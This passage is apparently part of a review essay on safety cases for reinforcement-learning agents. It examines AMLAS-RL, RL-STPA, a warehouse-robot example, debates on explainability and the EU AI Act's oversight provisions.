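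The international standard quoted in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) also requires developers to state their assumptions. For example, a crash rate from a simulator supports a claim about a real warehouse only if the simulator behaves like the warehouse.

In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) argues that a safety case is meant to show that the people responsible understand the risks well enough to accept them. Software can now produce safety documents quickly, and Bloomfield worries that reviewers will mistake a coherent document for their own understanding.

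### An agent that keeps learning

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outline a safety case for an agent that continues to learn after deployment. Under the top claim that the system is acceptably safe, developers have to show that:

- the agent's current behaviour is safe;
- the agent can change its behaviour in response to rewards without creating a new hazard;
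- if it can't, it can move safely into a fail-safe state, with limited functions;
- the fail-safe state is itself safe.

Moving into the fail-safe state can be dangerous too. Bragg and Habli give the example of a car that delays handing control to a human driver until its speed and the conditions are suitable.

The agent also has to recognise when it is approaching an accident. Bragg and Habli want developers to define leading indicators, which are warning signs that appear before an accident. A shrinking safety margin could be one. They say defining these indicators depends on being able to understand and explain the agent's behaviour, but they don't name a method for doing so. They point out that the developers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, could not explain many of its moves.

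The outline contains no evidence for any of the four sub-claims. A list of critical states compiled before deployment could support the claim about current behaviour, but only until the agent learns something new.

### AMLAS-RL stage by stage

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety cases for machine learning, to reinforcement learning. The adapted version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages, each of which produces part of the safety argument. The paper demonstrates it on a simulated delivery vehicle.

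1. **Scoping.** The team describes the environment and sets the safety requirements. The vehicle has to cross an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage its goods. It must arrive before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The 20-step limit came from a structured hazard study.
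2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates these into requirements for the learned component. The vehicle's policy controls everything it does, so the requirements stay the same.
3. **Data management.** A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data, so the team writes plans for training and testing instead of collecting a dataset. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers can't see.
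4. **Model learning.** The developers design the reward, train the agent and run 1,000 trials with randomly placed objects.
5. **Verification.** The separate team runs 500 more random trials and 250 in which the vehicle starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also builds a simplified probability model from another 5,000 trials and analyses it with a model checker.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the agent inside the complete system and logs the sequence of states that leads to each failure.

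The results were:

| Requirement | Developers' trials | Random verification | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives with energy left (at least 60%) | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones (limit 20) | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hits the obstacle (at most 10%) | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met its requirements on average but missed two when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to stage 3. The verification team found the weakness by choosing a risky situation and testing it, without any explanation of the policy.

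With 250 trials, the margin of error on 57.6% is about 6 percentage points, so the shortfall in arrivals could be due to chance. The 60.2% could also have passed by chance, because the developers would have needed about 62.5% in their 1,000 trials to be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 60%.

The team also compared the average time in unsafe zones with a limit that should apply to each mission. If three missions in four spent 5 steps there and the fourth spent 49, the average would be 16, but a quarter of missions would still be far over the limit.

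In the developers' trials, about 32% of missions neither arrived nor crashed, so the vehicle must have run out of energy. Successful missions used only about 89 of the 250 units on average, which suggests that many of the others got stuck. No stage of AMLAS-RL requires anyone to find out why, because the vehicle met its 60% target. An explanation might help here, but AMLAS-RL treats explainable reinforcement learning as a separate area of research. It does suggest that model checking might reveal habits such as staying close to objects.

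The paper also contains the kind of error that Bloomfield worries about. As printed, the reward formula subtracts a negative cost, so the vehicle would gain 10 points for hitting the obstacle. The model-checking formulas swap the codes for arriving and crashing. These are probably slips in the write-up, since the results match the intended formulas, but a reviewer who checked only that every document existed would miss them.

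### Working backwards from the accident

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of component failures. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, identify the hazards that could lead to them, and ask which control actions would create those hazards. The resulting list of dangerous situations doesn't depend on the agent's Q-values. If analysts think of a vehicle braking hard ahead, it goes on the list even if the Q-values don't single it out.

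STPA normally examines the separate parts of a control system, but a neural policy has no such parts. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the agent's mission into phases and tests the trained policy in each. It adds disturbances such as sensor noise, delayed responses and wind, then uses the failures to set operating limits and change the training.

The case study uses a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It divides the drone's mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, but reports results only for obstacle avoidance. It identifies four unsafe actions in that phase: not avoiding an obstacle, avoiding one that isn't there, reacting too late, and reacting too weakly or too briefly.

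The drone got past a single tree in every test in still air and in a light breeze of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, its success rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the drone reacting too strongly or too weakly. They don't report a test that combines the cluster with wind.

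They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in training. Their evidence is too weak to support this. They describe 20 flights per condition, and a drone that succeeds in 19 of 20 flights could still have a failure rate of about 22%. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which they define as a hazard in their own analysis. Their earlier slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (2025), report that the drone kept the minimum distance in the baseline test.

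The slides also show that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%, a result the paper leaves for future work. This repair is promising, but the slides don't give the number of flights the team ran afterwards or show whether more training without wind would have helped too. They also label the 55% condition "heavy wind", while the paper labels it medium.

RL-STPA calls for analysts to use interpretability techniques to find critical decision points in failed runs, but the case study reports no such analysis. The team diagnosed the failures from the drone's flight paths. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every way the agent might fail, and that a real flight may reveal problems the simulator can't reproduce.

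### A fragment of a safety case for a warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants to claim that its warehouse robot's policy acts safely in all critical states. The company first has to define "critical" and "safely", for instance as states where some available action could injure a person and the robot avoids every such action. The argument then needs the following sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | What an explanation can add |
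|---|---|---|
| The list of critical states is complete | Hazard analysis, incident records, and simulated mistakes in randomly chosen states that are *not* on the list | Suggestions for missing states, but no proof that none are missing |
| The robot acts safely in every listed state | Repeated tests of each kind of state, with different people, loads, lighting and floor conditions | A reason to expect the same behaviour in untested variations, once further tests confirm it |
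| The simulator is valid | Comparisons with the real robot's braking, sensors and surroundings, especially in the listed states | Signs that the policy relies on something that exists only in the simulator |

Explanations help most with the robot's behaviour in listed states. Suppose the robot stopped for a person in all 500 tests, but everyone in them wore an orange vest. If a saliency map shows that the robot responds to the vest, the developers should repeat the tests without vests and use those results, rather than the map, as evidence in the safety case.

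Completeness is much harder to support. Suppose the list contains 200 kinds of state but leaves out a person crouching behind a pallet while the robot reverses. If the robot doesn't stop for that person, the claim about "all critical states" is false, however well it did in the other 200. If it does stop, the claim may be true, but the company has no evidence for it.

The company could make a weaker claim, that unlisted critical states are rare. To support it, testers could draw 3,000 unlisted states at random from normal operation and simulate mistakes in each. If none turned out to be critical, they could be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of unlisted states are critical. But a robot that makes one decision per second makes 3,600 an hour, so it could still encounter more than three unlisted critical states every hour. To lower that limit to one every 10,000 hours, testers would need to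 sample about 108 million states and find no critical ones. Importance sampling could reduce that number, but only if the testers already had some idea of which states were likely to be critical.

### Does assurance need explanations?

The best argument for explanations is that a system can score well for the wrong reasons. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) builds a safety argument for a system that advises doctors on taking patients off mechanical ventilation, and uses explanations as part of the evidence. Medicine often has no precise specification to test a model against, so it helps to check whether the model relies on clinically sensible information. The sepsis policy that COOL-MC analysed may not, since it seemed to rely mainly on the previous dose. Even so, the healthcare paper concludes that explanations are not enough on their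 own.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls explainability a central requirement for autonomous systems. Some of its reasons, such as user acceptance, have little to do with preventing accidents. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes a useful restriction that a requirement such as interpretability counts as a safety requirement only if developers can clearly link it to a safety outcome.

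Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case against relying on explanations of black-box models. An explanation that matched a neural network perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, a user can't tell which cases are in the other 10%. Rudin also shows a picture for which the saliency map explaining the label "husky" is nearly identical to the one explaining "flute". Rudin proposes using models that people can read directly instead, and reports that a three-rule model predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses over 130 factors.

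Readable models are harder to build for a robot. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful features, not from camera images and long sequences of actions. Rudin also notes that people can handle only about seven items at once, and the decision trees for the highway shield have far more nodes than that. The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to simplified copies of a whole model. STACHE's explanations cover only one state and its neighbours, and can be exactly right.

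Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer to surround the network with simpler components that can stop it from doing harm, much as a shield does, rather than depend on understanding it. Traditional assurance requires almost complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. In the warehouse, a laser scanner could cut the motors whenever anything comes within a metre, and the safety case would then concentrate on the scanner and the brakes. But the scanner wouldn't prevent the robot from dropping a load off a high shelf. Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge that many guards need machine learning themselves to perceive their surroundings.

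Developers can write a safety case without explanations. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete one for a pedestrian emergency-braking system whose models don't explain their outputs. Adding explanations also gives developers more to prove. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says explanations could give a certification authority confidence, but that concrete methods for showing an explanation is correct are still lacking. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision support, cites experimental evidence that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognise. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues that explanations can make self-driving cars safer, but says that automotive researchers have not yet rigorously explored the benefits.

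A correct explanation may also fail to suggest a repair. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that several sets of inputs may each be enough to cause a failure. If either glare on the floor or a faulty distance reading is enough to make the robot steer into a shelf, removing the glare won't help while the reading is still wrong. The paper therefore adds necessary explanations, which are better suited to avoiding failures.

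The critics are right that a sensible-looking explanation is poor evidence of safety, but developers can still treat it as a hypothesis to test, as Atrey and colleagues recommend for saliency maps. Developers should therefore use explanations mainly to look for hazards, and base the safety case on the tests that follow.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to explain every action an agent takes. Its main provisions on transparency and human oversight, Articles 13 and 14, apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and not every warehouse robot is in that class. These requirements take effect in stages.

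Article 13 requires instructions that tell the organisation using the system about its accuracy, its limits, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health or safety. This comes close to requiring a list of hazardous situations, though the list need not include unforeseeable ones. The instructions must also cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, such as a refused loan, which differs from an explanation of why a robot braked.

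Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Explanations are one way to help people interpret the output, but the Act doesn't prescribe a method.

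British nuclear regulation puts more weight on the safety case itself. Bloomfield draws on the regulator's Safety Assessment Principles to argue that decision makers must understand the risks well enough to take responsibility for them. Standards for individual industries have been slower to adapt to machine learning. Imrie and colleagues note that conventional standards have traditionally failed to address it, and they cite proposals to adapt ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

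A stop button may satisfy part of Article 14 without protecting anyone when the system is in a critical state. If a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 3 metres before it begins to brake, and it needs more distance to stop.
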